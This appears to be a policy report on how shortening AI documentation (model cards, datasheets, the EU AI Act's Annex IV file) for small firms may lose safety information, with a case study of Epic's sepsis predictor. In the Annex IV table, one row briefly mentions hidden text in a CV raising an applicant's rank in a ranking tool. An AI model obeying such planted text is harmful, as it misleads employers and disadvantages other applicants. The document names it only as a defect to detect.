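# How much safety information is lost when AI documentation is simplified for small developers

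## What AI documentation contains and how information in it can be lost

AI documentation is the written record of how a developer built and tested an AI system and what the system is for. Some of it is public, such as the page or two that often accompanies a newly released model, and some stays in a company's files until an inspector asks for it. People outside the company depend on these records because they rarely see the data or the code, and because examining the finished system would not tell them, for instance, why its developers chose one design over another.

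Small developers have little time to write documentation, so lawmakers and template designers have begun to offer them shorter forms. A shorter form may omit only clutter, or it may omit information someone needed to foresee a dangerous failure. No published study appears to measure directly how much safety information is lost, so any answer has to rely on partial evidence.

### Datasheets, model cards and technical documentation

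Electronics manufacturers supply every component with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020; first draft circulated March 2018) proposed that people who assemble datasets for machine learning do the same. The paper compared a biased dataset to a faulty capacitor, whose effects spread through the whole circuit. Its datasheet has seven groups of questions that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. For example, the creators are asked whether their sample represents the larger set it came from, and how they checked.

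Later in 2018, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page document to accompany trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They objected that systematic errors in commercial models had been discovered only after the models were in use. They cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. A model card therefore states a model's uses, training, test results and limits, and it includes subgroup results, which are test results given separately for groups defined by traits such as age, sex or skin type.

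The same paper includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model was wrong far more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled people in other groups as smiling. An average over all faces would have hidden this difference. The entry for results by age and sex is a revealing field, meaning an item on the form whose truthful answer would let a competent reader see a given failure before it does harm.

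Datasheets and model cards began as voluntary proposals, but the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the developer must write this documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, under rules that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended in July 2026.

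### Who reads the documents

The legal file's official readers are national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that the EU authorises to certify products), which use it to judge whether a system meets the law. According to *PASTA* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems against several policies at once, most regulatory audits of AI rely on documents as their main evidence. Researchers read datasheets to choose data or to rebuild a dataset they cannot obtain. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model would use its model card to seek a remedy.

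Buyers also use AI documentation. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, sends vendors a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about the AI they sell. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials about them.

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, and concluded that no single form of documentation serves all readers equally well. A long technical report that suits a researcher is of little use to a procurement officer. They also point out that auditors judging how a company manages risk depend on documents more than anyone else, since testing the system won't produce that information. Simplifying the documentation could therefore leave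 such an auditor with nothing to check, even if a buyer would never notice what was cut.

### What the fields cover

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the EU file. Most of these items, and most of those in the two voluntary documents, fall into nine categories.

| Family of fields | EU technical documentation | Model card or datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose, provider, version | Intended uses and users, uses to avoid |
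| Data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data | Most of the datasheet, and a short section of the model card |
| Design choices | Reasons and assumptions, what the system optimises for, trade-offs | Model type, training method, decision thresholds |
| Test results | Procedures, test data, metrics, signed and dated reports | Metrics, test data, margins of uncertainty |
| Subgroup results | Accuracy for the people or groups the system is meant for | Results by group and by combinations of groups |
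| Known limits | Limits in performance, foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk | Caveats, ethical considerations, groups missing from the test data |
| Instructions | Instructions for use, human oversight measures | Recommendations for use |
| Monitoring | Plan for tracking performance after sale | No section of its own |
| Changes | Changes over the system's life, including planned ones | Version and date, plans for updating the dataset |

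The columns differ most near the bottom. A model card describes a model at release, while the EU file is also supposed to cover the system afterwards. If a model works well at first and then degrades because its users change, a model card has no obvious field that would show this.

But Annex IV also calls for photographs or illustrations of a product's external features, where the AI is part of a product, and for a copy of the declaration that the system conforms to EU law. Neither seems likely to expose many dangerous failures, so some of the documentation can probably be cut without losing important warnings.

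### Four conditions for exposing a failure

A form needs more than the right fields to inform its readers. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that laws requiring one party to inform another regularly fail because lawmakers, disclosers and readers must each succeed at their part of a long series of steps. The paper covers loans, consent to surgery and consumer contracts, where the reader is usually an amateur. A trained certifier should do better than a mortgage applicant, so the paper's pessimism about readers applies only partly to AI documentation. The idea that disclosure depends on a series of steps applies well, since four things have to happen for an AI document to expose a failure.

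Safety information can be lost because a documentation form has no field for it. A form without a field for subgroup results, for example, will probably miss the smile detector's poor performance on older men, even if the developer is honest. Where no fixed form exists, each developer decides what to include, and the documentation is inconsistent. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of model documentation, counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. It proposes a core of 20 to 30 fields for all high-impact models, with examples such as intended use, main benchmarks, broad types of training data and known risk areas. Subgroup results are not among the examples, and a core without them would probably miss failures that appear in only one group.

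The developer has to fill the field in (f). Winecoff and Bogen found that staff under time pressure sometimes leave a question unanswered rather than look for the information. Their employers tend to reward product work over documentation, and the person who has to write a document is often not the one who benefits from it being good. The usual measure of this step is the completion rate, the share of a document's applicable fields that are filled in. It tends to be low for test results on public model cards.

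Layout can also affect which questions get answered. An early version of the datasheet had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but Gebru and colleagues found that product teams were likely to avoid such questions when they were grouped together, so the questions were spread across the other sections. Vendors may also lack the information themselves. Several told Kuehnert and colleagues that they had built on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not know what had gone into it.

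The answer has to be true and specific (t). The FactSheets did worst on this requirement. Of the 39, 21 reported no performance results, but 18 of those 21 named a metric, so anyone checking only for blank fields would have judged most of the 21 complete. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test data. On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest possible score. In one answer, the vendor said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

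Vendors were vague because they saw the FactSheet partly as advertising and feared that competitors would obtain it through public-records requests. They might give better answers in a confidential file backed by legal penalties, but Kuehnert and colleagues leave that question open.

Answers can also be specific but wrong. Winecoff and Bogen describe developers who copied text from documents about other systems, and others who misunderstood bias and therefore wrote that it wasn't a concern for their own system. Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced model cards, wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator. Gebru and colleagues, who introduced datasheets, likewise wrote that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains.

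Finally, a reader has to recognise the problem and act (r). Both officials and vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that public agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. One city finance specialist wanted to know only how the product would solve the problem, not the technical detail.

Even when people recognize safety information, it can fail to affect their decisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of industrial disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A few engineers had warned repeatedly, and correctly, that launching in cold weather outside the rockets' design range raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from determining the decision. Kroll and colleagues conclude that documents help only as part of a working practice in which people use them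 to make decisions. They reason from past accidents and do not measure how often AI documentation fails to inform decisions.

### From the conditions to a measure of loss

The chance that a document exposes a given failure is the product of the four conditions:

**chance of detection = a × f × t × r**

The factor f is the share of requested revealing fields that developers fill in, t is the share of those answers that are true and specific, and r is the share of the true and specific answers that lead a reader to recognise the failure and act.

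Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply the small failure probabilities that manufacturers quote for single components, get a tiny number and stop worrying. The multiplication above also needs care, because it is sound only if all four factors describe the same documents and the same readers. Multiplying a completion rate from hobbyists' models by a detection rate from a laboratory experiment would not give the success rate of a European certifier.

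The loss from shortening a form can then be written as a sum over all the failures that might occur:

**loss = sum of severity × (chance of detection with the full form − chance with the short form)**

A positive result means that the short form gives less warning of serious harm. A negative result means that shortening helped.

Shortening a form can increase the number of failures it exposes, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose there are 100 potential failures. The full form has a field that could reveal each one, but developers fill in only 40% of those fields, half of the answers are true and specific, and readers act on half of those. The full form exposes 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 failures. The short form covers only 60 of the failures, but developers fill in 80% of its fields because it takes less work. With the other two factors unchanged, it exposes 60 × 0.8 × 0.5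 × 0.5 = 12 failures, two more than the full form.

Now let the 40 failures that the short form leaves out be graver than the 60 it keeps. The full form catches four of the 40 and six of the 60. The short form catches none of the 40 and 12 of the 60. Counting each of the 60 as one unit of severity gives these totals:

| Severity of each dropped failure (invented) | Severity exposed by full form | Severity exposed by short form | Loss |
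|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the rest) | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 46 | 12 | 34 |

The middle row is surprising because the short form's advantage vanishes when the dropped failures are only one and a half times as grave as the others. If they are ten times as grave, filling in every remaining field would raise the short form's total only to 15, which is not enough to restore its advantage.

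The example simplifies in at least two ways. First, it assumes that only one field can reveal each failure. A weakness in older patients, for instance, might show up in both the subgroup results and the description of the training data. If each field alone gave a 10% chance of detection and the two were independent, together they would give 19%, and deleting one would still leave 10%. In practice, a developer who skips one of these fields probably skips the other, so the second field likely adds less than this. Second, the example treats shortening as the removal of whole fields. A form can instead keep every heading and ask for a summary under each, which leaves a unchanged but could lower t. If t in the short form fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the form would expose 9.6 failures, fewer than the full form's 10.

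Shortening AI documentation may remove evidence needed to judge harm. According to Winecoff and Bogen, the reasoning behind design decisions is often crucial for that judgment, and it is also among the hardest things to automate. Someone shortening a form to save developers time would therefore be tempted to cut that reasoning first.

Shortening a form is also expected to get more of the remaining fields completed and read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe how overlong forms overwhelm both the people who write them and the people who read them, and Kroll and colleagues argue that a large amount of irrelevant and incorrect documentation can be worse than none. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider also thought that lawmakers have no good criteria for deciding what to leave out, and may reasonably fear that "less is not enough". In the invented example, if all failures were equally serious, completion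 of the remaining fields would have to rise from 40% to about 67% before the short form matched the long one.

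## The European Union's simplified form for small and mid-sized firms

The European Commission has to write the simplified form that the AI Act offers smaller firms. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had published one, even in draft. The surrounding law already shows what information could be lost, who would read it and how much the Commission could cut.

### Which firms may use the form

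Under Article 11 of the Act, the technical documentation must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It must give authorities and notified bodies, "in a clear and comprehensive form", the information they need to check this, and contain at least the elements listed in Annex IV.

A system counts as high-risk because of its use, regardless of the developer's size. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit, along with safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "provider" can be a single person giving the system away for free. A five-person company can sell a CV sorter that rejects as many applicants as a multinational's, and the developer's small size doesn't reduce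 the harm to those applicants.

A firm's size affects only whether it qualifies for the relief. The original Act of 2024 already let any SME (under 250 staff, with financial limits) provide the Annex IV elements "in a simplified manner", on a form aimed at small and microenterprises, and required notified bodies to accept that form. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept both rules when it took effect on 27 July 2026. It also made small mid-caps (SMCs), which have under 750 staff, eligible and required the Commission to design the form for both SMEs and SMCs.

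One form now has to suit both a start-up of four people and a small mid-cap company of 700. The Commission could ask for more than it would have asked of microenterprises, since a small mid-cap can probably manage it. Or it could ask only for what the start-up can manage, in which case the larger company would also write less than it could.

Developers do not have to write the file yet. The 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before the relevant date need no file until their design changes significantly, although developers must make systems meant for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030. Some high-risk systems in use in 2029 may therefore have no file, full or simplified.

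### What each point of Annex IV could reveal

Suppose a company with 40 staff sells software that ranks job applicants. For each point of Annex IV, the table gives one invented failure that an authority could learn about from a true and specific answer.

| Point | What the developer must provide | What an authority could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, version, connected hardware and software, user interface, instructions | The company built the tool for warehouse jobs but sells it for nursing jobs |
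| 2(a) | Development steps, including other companies' models and tools | The tool relies on a bought-in language model that nobody tested on CVs |
| 2(b) | Design choices, assumptions, what the system optimises for, trade-offs | The tool imitates past hiring decisions, including biased ones |
| 2(c) | Architecture and computing resources | The component that reads CVs drops any text in tables, so the ranking ignores it |
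| 2(d) | Training data: origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | Data cleaning removed everyone with a career break |
| 2(e) | Assessment of the human oversight needed | Recruiters see a score without reasons and cannot spot a wrong one |
| 2(f) | Planned changes to the system | The tool retrains itself on recruiters' choices without a check |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, test data, metrics, logs, signed and dated reports | The company tested the tool on the same applicants it trained it on |
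| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Hidden text in a CV can raise an applicant's rank |
| 3 | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms, input requirements | Accuracy is much lower for applicants over 55 |
| 4 | Why the chosen metrics suit the system | The headline accuracy figure is uninformative |
| 5 | Risk management system | The company identified a hazard and did nothing about it |
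| 6 | Changes over the system's life | The last major update came after the last test |
| 7 | Standards applied, or other solutions used instead | The company has no method for meeting one of the Act's requirements |
| 8 | Copy of the declaration of conformity | The declaration is missing or covers an older version |
| 9 | System for monitoring performance after sale, including a plan | Nobody would notice if accuracy fell |

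Parts of Annex IV could be shortened with little risk. Besides the declaration in point 8, the description of the user interface could be brief, since an authority rarely needs it in detail. Annex IV also covers human oversight twice, in points 2(e) and 3, and changes to the system twice, in points 2(f) and 6. Anyone condensing the list would probably start with these repetitions, and merging the two entries on oversight seems harmless.

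Merging the test results in 2(g) with point 3 would be riskier, even though both deal with accuracy, because the results are the evidence for the conclusion the developer states in point 3. The company might write there that accuracy was similar in all age groups. If only nine of the test applicants were over 55, that conclusion would mean very little, and an authority would learn the number only from the test reports.

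Point 4 can help catch a misleading accuracy figure, though it is also tempting to cut because it asks for a justification rather than a fact. If 95% of applicants are unsuitable for a job, a tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. A developer who has to explain why accuracy is the right measure may notice this, and so may the reader.

Point 7 may well be the longest entry for a small firm. A developer that follows an official European standard can simply cite it, but one with no standard to follow must describe its own solutions in detail. The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, so the length of the file depends partly on their progress.

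The legislators have already loosened point 9. The Commission was going to require a harmonised template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 regulation replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The plan remains part of the file. Businesses had argued that monitoring differs too much between sectors for one template. This is plausible, but authorities will find it harder to spot a plan that lacks detail when plans follow different formats.

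### Whether the form may leave elements out

The phrase "in a simplified manner" could mean that small firms describe every Annex IV element more briefly, or that the form may drop some elements.

The wording of Article 11 suggests that small firms may describe the Annex IV elements more briefly but may not omit them. Small firms "may provide the elements" in a simplified manner, which implies that they do provide them, and the preceding sentence calls the elements a minimum. Article 11 also gives the Commission a separate power to amend Annex IV, and Parliament or the Council can block an amendment by objecting within three months. It would be odd if the Commission could avoid that scrutiny by leaving an element off the simplified form.

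Other parts of the 2026 regulation support the same conclusion, because they cut requirements openly. One provision lets the Commission limit certain duties, including Article 11, for AI in products where sectoral law protects people at least as well. Another shortens the registration form for developers who work in a high-risk area but judge that their own system poses no significant risk. They no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system, though they must still document their assessment and show it to authorities on request. The summary was useful because a weak reason would have suggested that the developer had misclassified its system. Its removal shows that simplification can remove safety information, but also that the legislators named the items they wanted to delete, and they named none in Annex IV.

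The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law, also support brevity. Recital 2 describes the amendments as easing compliance without reducing protection. Recital 6 extends relief to SMCs "where appropriate while safeguarding the overarching objectives and level of protection". An earlier draft from the Council of the European Union (2026) said only that the measures should be extended to SMCs, so the safeguard was added during the negotiations.

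The best textual argument that the simplified form may omit information comes from comparing it with Article 17(2), which covers quality management, the internal procedures a developer uses to keep its systems compliant. That article lets firms scale these procedures to their size, but says they must "in any event, respect the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". Article 63, which lets SMEs simplify parts of quality management, contains a similar safeguard. The sentences on the simplified form contain none, so one could infer that the legislators meant to allow deeper cuts there. This inference seems weak, because the file must still demonstrate compliance whatever form it takes.

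Company advisers sometimes describe the relief more loosely than the law does. The law firm Gleiss Lutz summarised the Commission's proposal as letting firms submit "certain elements" in simplified form, which suggests that the rest stay at full length. The German AI Association (2026), a trade body, reads Article 17(2) as permitting "a reduced set" of quality management processes, although the article provides only for proportionate implementation. A firm that runs fewer processes will also have fewer records to use when filling in its form.

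A simplified form that dropped an Annex IV element would probably be open to legal challenge, but this protects the headings more than their contents. Annex IV asks for a "detailed description" of several things, including risk management and planned changes, and the most obvious way to simplify the form is to ask for less detail. A developer could answer point 5, on risk management, with "we review risks every quarter" and the form would be complete. It would still cover the same failures, but far fewer answers might be specific enough to reveal them.

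### What the missing form prevents anyone from measuring

Article 11 sets no deadline for the form, although other parts of the 2026 regulation give the Commission dates for its guidance. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the regulation, listed a dozen planned sets of guidelines. The list included simplified quality management but not the documentation form. The Commission is further along with a different template, and its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire for organisations that use high-risk systems.

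A small firm that wants to simplify its documentation must use the official form. If the form is not ready by 2 December 2027, a 40-person company will have to write the full Annex IV file like everyone else, so a company preparing early has to plan for that.

Nobody can compare the form's fields with Annex IV until a draft appears. That comparison would be the easiest part of estimating the loss of safety information, and anyone could do it in an afternoon. Unofficial templates give some idea of what a short form might keep, but they do not bind the Commission.

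The remaining factors, completion and truthfulness, will take longer to measure because they require files that firms have filled in, and no firm yet has to produce even the full file. Most of these files will also be confidential, so authorities and notified bodies may be the only ones able to compare long files with short ones, and Article 11 does not require them to do so.

### Who would read the form

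Notified bodies must accept the simplified form, but for most of the uses in Annex III, no outside expert will read it. The developer of a system for hiring, education or credit assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and keeps the file. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems such as remote face recognition can require a notified body, and their developers may still assess themselves if they have applied the relevant standards in full. Accordingly, the European Union's new list of specialisms for notified bodies has codes for biometrics and for regulated products, but none for hiring, education or credit.

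Products follow the procedures of their own sector. For example, a notified body may examine an AI medical device, in which case an expert would read the form before the device is sold. The Act lets notified bodies demand further evidence, run tests and, where necessary, obtain access to the data. A short form therefore does less harm here, provided it contains enough to alert the expert to possible problems.

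Only the developer reads the CV tool's file before the sale. This weakens the case for a long file, since no outsider would see the warning in time. The file's main use is then to prompt the developer's own testing. If the form omits a question about accuracy among older applicants, the developer may never run a test that the question might have led it to run.

Outsiders would usually see the file later, perhaps after a complaint. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can demand it, and bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain it through those authorities. An authority could still use the file to stop a harm from spreading, but only if the developer ran the necessary tests and recorded the relevant facts at the time.

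Another possible reader is a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one. The 2026 regulation requires the original developer to give this company sufficient technical documentation and tell it about known limitations and failure modes, unless the developer had ruled out high-risk use. This could help with a problem Kuehnert and colleagues found among American vendors, who often did not know what had gone into the models they built on.

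Penalties give developers some reason to answer truthfully, but the 2026 regulation weakened these penalties for SMCs. The Act sets the maximum fine for giving authorities misleading information at €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. For SMCs, the maximum used to be the higher of the two and is now the lower, as it already was for SMEs. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €7.5 million to €1 million.

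### The case for relief

The European Commission expects only small savings from extending the form to SMCs. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) uses the original impact assessment's figure of about €8,000 per system for the cost of documentation and providing information. It assumes that relief would cut this by a quarter, saving €2,000, and multiplies that by 1,250 companies to get €2.5 million a year. This is less than 1% of the €297–433 million that it expects the AI amendments to save in total. The estimate excludes SMEs because they have had the right to a simplified form since 2024.

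The figure of 1,250 companies does not follow from the Commission's assumptions. The Commission starts with 38,000 SMCs and assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules affect 10% of the developers. Multiplying these gives about 520 companies and a saving of roughly €1 million. Leaving out the 41% gives about 1,270, so the Commission may have skipped that step. The Commission also assumed the 25%, without a form to test it on.

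The sum per company is still useful. At the €40 an hour that the Commission uses elsewhere in the same document, €2,000 pays for 50 hours of work. In discussing quality management, the German AI Association argues that disproportionate rules divert resources from safety testing to paperwork and consultants. Fifty hours might well be enough to test a CV tool on older applicants, which could do more for safety than a longer file, but the company is not required to spend the time that way.

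Trade associations think the real costs are higher than the official figures. The German AI Association cites interviews with a mid-sized industrial AI company that spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants, and with a legal technology firm that faced about a thousand pages of applicable rules. These accounts concern regulation as a whole, and the association calls them representative without showing that they are. In *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), the European AI Forum complains of duplicate documentation under overlapping laws. Duplication is a good reason to merge files, which Article 11 already allows for AI in regulated products, but not to require less information.

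The German AI Association also warns that one funding round or a burst of hiring could push a company past the SME limit and into the full requirements before its compliance staff can catch up. Including small mid-caps (SMCs) helps such a company, but it mostly moves the threshold from 250 employees to 750.

Small firms seem to want clarity more than brevity. When the European Commission consulted a panel of SMEs, 30% named uncertainty about the law's scope and rules among their difficulties, and 18% named access to standards, guidance or other tools. Only 12% mentioned limited resources, and 8% bureaucracy or duplication. The consultation drew only 106 responses and covered several digital laws, so the percentages are rough. But they suggest that a clear official form would help small firms even if it were no shorter than Annex IV, and that the lack of one is part of their burden.

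Missing standards also appear to cost companies far more than long documents do. The Commission estimated that applying the high-risk rules before standards were ready would cost companies an extra €68–204 million a year, at least 27 times what it hoped to save by simplifying documentation for small mid-cap companies (SMCs). The cost estimate rests on a survey with 44 responses. Even if it is several times too high, finishing the standards would help small developers more than shortening the form, without removing any fields.

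### The case against relief

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, collected objections to the proposal. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was concerned about extending the special regime to SMCs. Joshua Franco of Amnesty International warned that the changes would further weaken "the already weak transparency requirements" for high-risk systems. The legal researcher Kamrul Faisal also thought the package risked weakening safeguards. Most of the criticism concerned registration, AI literacy and the delay to the high-risk rules, and little of it addressed the documentation form. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, supported simplified documentation for mid-sized companies.

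Trade unionists have objected to a different change, the 2026 regulation's removal of machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and never brakes, leaving no record to show the driver why. They complain that Article 11 no longer applies to such a forklift, in either its full or simplified form. The legislators respond that the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's rules for other products take effect. If the Commission is on time and includes documentation, workers lose little. Ståhl and Romani doubt that technical standards can protect workers in the meantime, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

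The Commission's general reply to critics is that the amendments do not change the Act's scope or substantive requirements, so its effect on safety should not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote to approve the package, similarly said that the changes maintained the law's main provisions. This is largely right about Article 11, since a small developer must still test its system and manage its risks. But others rely on the file to find out whether it has done so. The Commission's reply does not address the possibility that authorities will detect fewer breaches, which would make people less safe even under the same requirements.

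Critics also objected that the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment. The Commission said the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) replied that the changes were substantive, and called the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". That criticism of the estimates seems fair for documentation, because the Commission put a monetary value on the hours saved but not on the information lost. The estimated saving is €2.5 million a year, so a single additional undetected failure costing that much annually would cancel it.

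The German AI Association supports the simplified form but warned the Commission not to strip it down until it "becomes meaningless", because firms depend on credible certificates. It asked the Commission to draft the form with notified bodies and representatives of small firms. Market surveillance authorities should probably be involved as well, because they are the outside readers most likely to need the file for AI systems used in hiring, education and credit.

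## A hospital sepsis predictor and the documents of twelve widely used models

No company has had to write the EU's file yet, but American hospitals already receive documents about the AI models they use, and researchers have compared some of them with the models' actual performance. One of the models predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis. Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to more than half of American hospitals, built the model into that software and described it in an information sheet called a model brief.

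### What the twelve documents contained

In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) gathered 15 guidelines on what developers of medical prediction models should report and merged duplicate items to get a list of 220. They obtained Epic's briefs for its 12 most widely adopted models as of March 2021, including the sepsis model and others that predict falls, readmissions and missed appointments. Four reviewers checked each brief against the list, and a fifth person settled their disagreements.

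The median brief contained 39% of the items that applied to it. Forty items appeared in more than 90% of the briefs, and 75 appeared in fewer than 10%. The table lists the main items in each group.

| Subject | In more than 90% of briefs | In fewer than 10% of briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training dataset, data cleaning | Amount of missing data |
| Model | Type of model | Coefficients or most predictive inputs |
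| Testing | Internal validation, performance measures | Margins of uncertainty, analysis of errors, results for combinations of subgroups, whether the people judging outcomes knew the model's inputs |
| Use | Users, role in care, possible effects on care, reasons for use | Materials for users, warnings on when to stop using the model |
| After installation | None named | Monitoring of input data and predictions |

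The commonly reported items mostly describe how Epic built a model and what it is for, while the rarely reported ones would help a reader work out when the model fails. External validation, which tests a model on data from places or times not used to build it, fell between the two groups, and only four of the 12 briefs described it. Only four briefs gave results by subgroup.

Completion ranged only from 31% to 47% across the briefs, and about two thirds of the 176 items that applied to any of the models were in nearly every brief or nearly none. This suggests that Epic's writers followed a common pattern, so the gaps probably come more from the company's template than from individual writers running out of time. Epic could fill some of the gaps by adding the missing items to its template. Others may be deliberate, since companies often treat details such as a model's coefficients (the weights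 on its inputs) as trade secrets.

Lu and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 39%, because the items differ in importance. The reviewers also scored Epic's documents leniently. They gave one brief credit for describing how the model was tested in a new setting, though it only told hospitals to contact a support representative about validation.

Some of the 220 items are clutter, but redundant statistics explain little of the gap. Seventy-seven items appear in only one guideline, and 28 are different measures of performance, many of them nearly redundant. Leaving out the performance measures raises the median only to 43%.

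How thorough a brief looks can depend on the guideline used to assess it. The sepsis brief contained 71% of the applicable items in MINIMAR, a short medical template, but only 15% of those in the ML Test Score, an engineering checklist that covers monitoring.

Epic is a large company with its own data science team, so these rates don't show how much a small firm would fill in. The sepsis model is more useful for finding out which fields matter.

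### What an outside test found

Epic developed the first version of the model using about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model updates each patient's risk score several times an hour and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold the hospital chooses.

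Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

The University of Michigan's health system had licensed the model, but nobody had independently validated its performance. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the health system's committee overseeing machine learning, therefore joined Andrew Wong and others in testing it on their hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019. In June 2021, they reported an AUROC of 0.63.

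*Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* summarises a study supported by the NHLBI, the US health institute that published the summary. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

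Doctors had noticed many of the cases without the model's help. Sixty percent of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed still received antibiotics on time, as did most of those it caught. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not. The model raised alerts in roughly 6,900 hospital stays, so about one in 38 of those stays involved a patient with sepsis whom it might have helped doctors treat sooner. About 680 other patients with sepsis got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

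False alarms can also distress staff. In MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient with lung disease whose shortness of breath and rapid heart rate triggered alerts. Warnings appeared two or three times a day, and nurses worried that they were failing their patients.

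Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, calling the study's set-up hypothetical and its alert threshold too low for doctors and nurses on the wards. But Michigan's hospital actually used that threshold, and it fell within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

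Epic's better argument was that some studies had found benefits. It cited research at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) described another study in which alerts led to faster treatment and shorter hospital stays. Even if the model is poor at finding new cases, an alert could help by prompting staff to act on a suspicion they already had. The Michigan result shows that a hospital could not rely on the accuracy figure in Epic's information sheet, but it does not prove that the model was useless.

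### Why the vendor's figure was higher

Singh traced the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic counted patients hospitals had billed for sepsis, although billing practices vary and often don't match the patient's actual illness. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh did not accuse Epic of an analytical error. The figure could be correct by Epic's own definition and still give a hospital little evidence of whether the model would help.

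The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The model registers the order and raises an alert at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. A simple evaluation would count this as a correct prediction made 45 minutes early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis 15 minutes before the alert.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) recalculated the model's accuracy across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, excluding predictions made after clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs of that suspicion.

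| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Entire hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

All three rows describe the same model at the same hospital. A developer could truthfully enter 0.87 under "AUROC" on a form, and a reader could not tell that the model did no better than chance before doctors acted. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a test or treatment order came before the patient met the criteria, so the timing affects most of the patients the model is meant to help.

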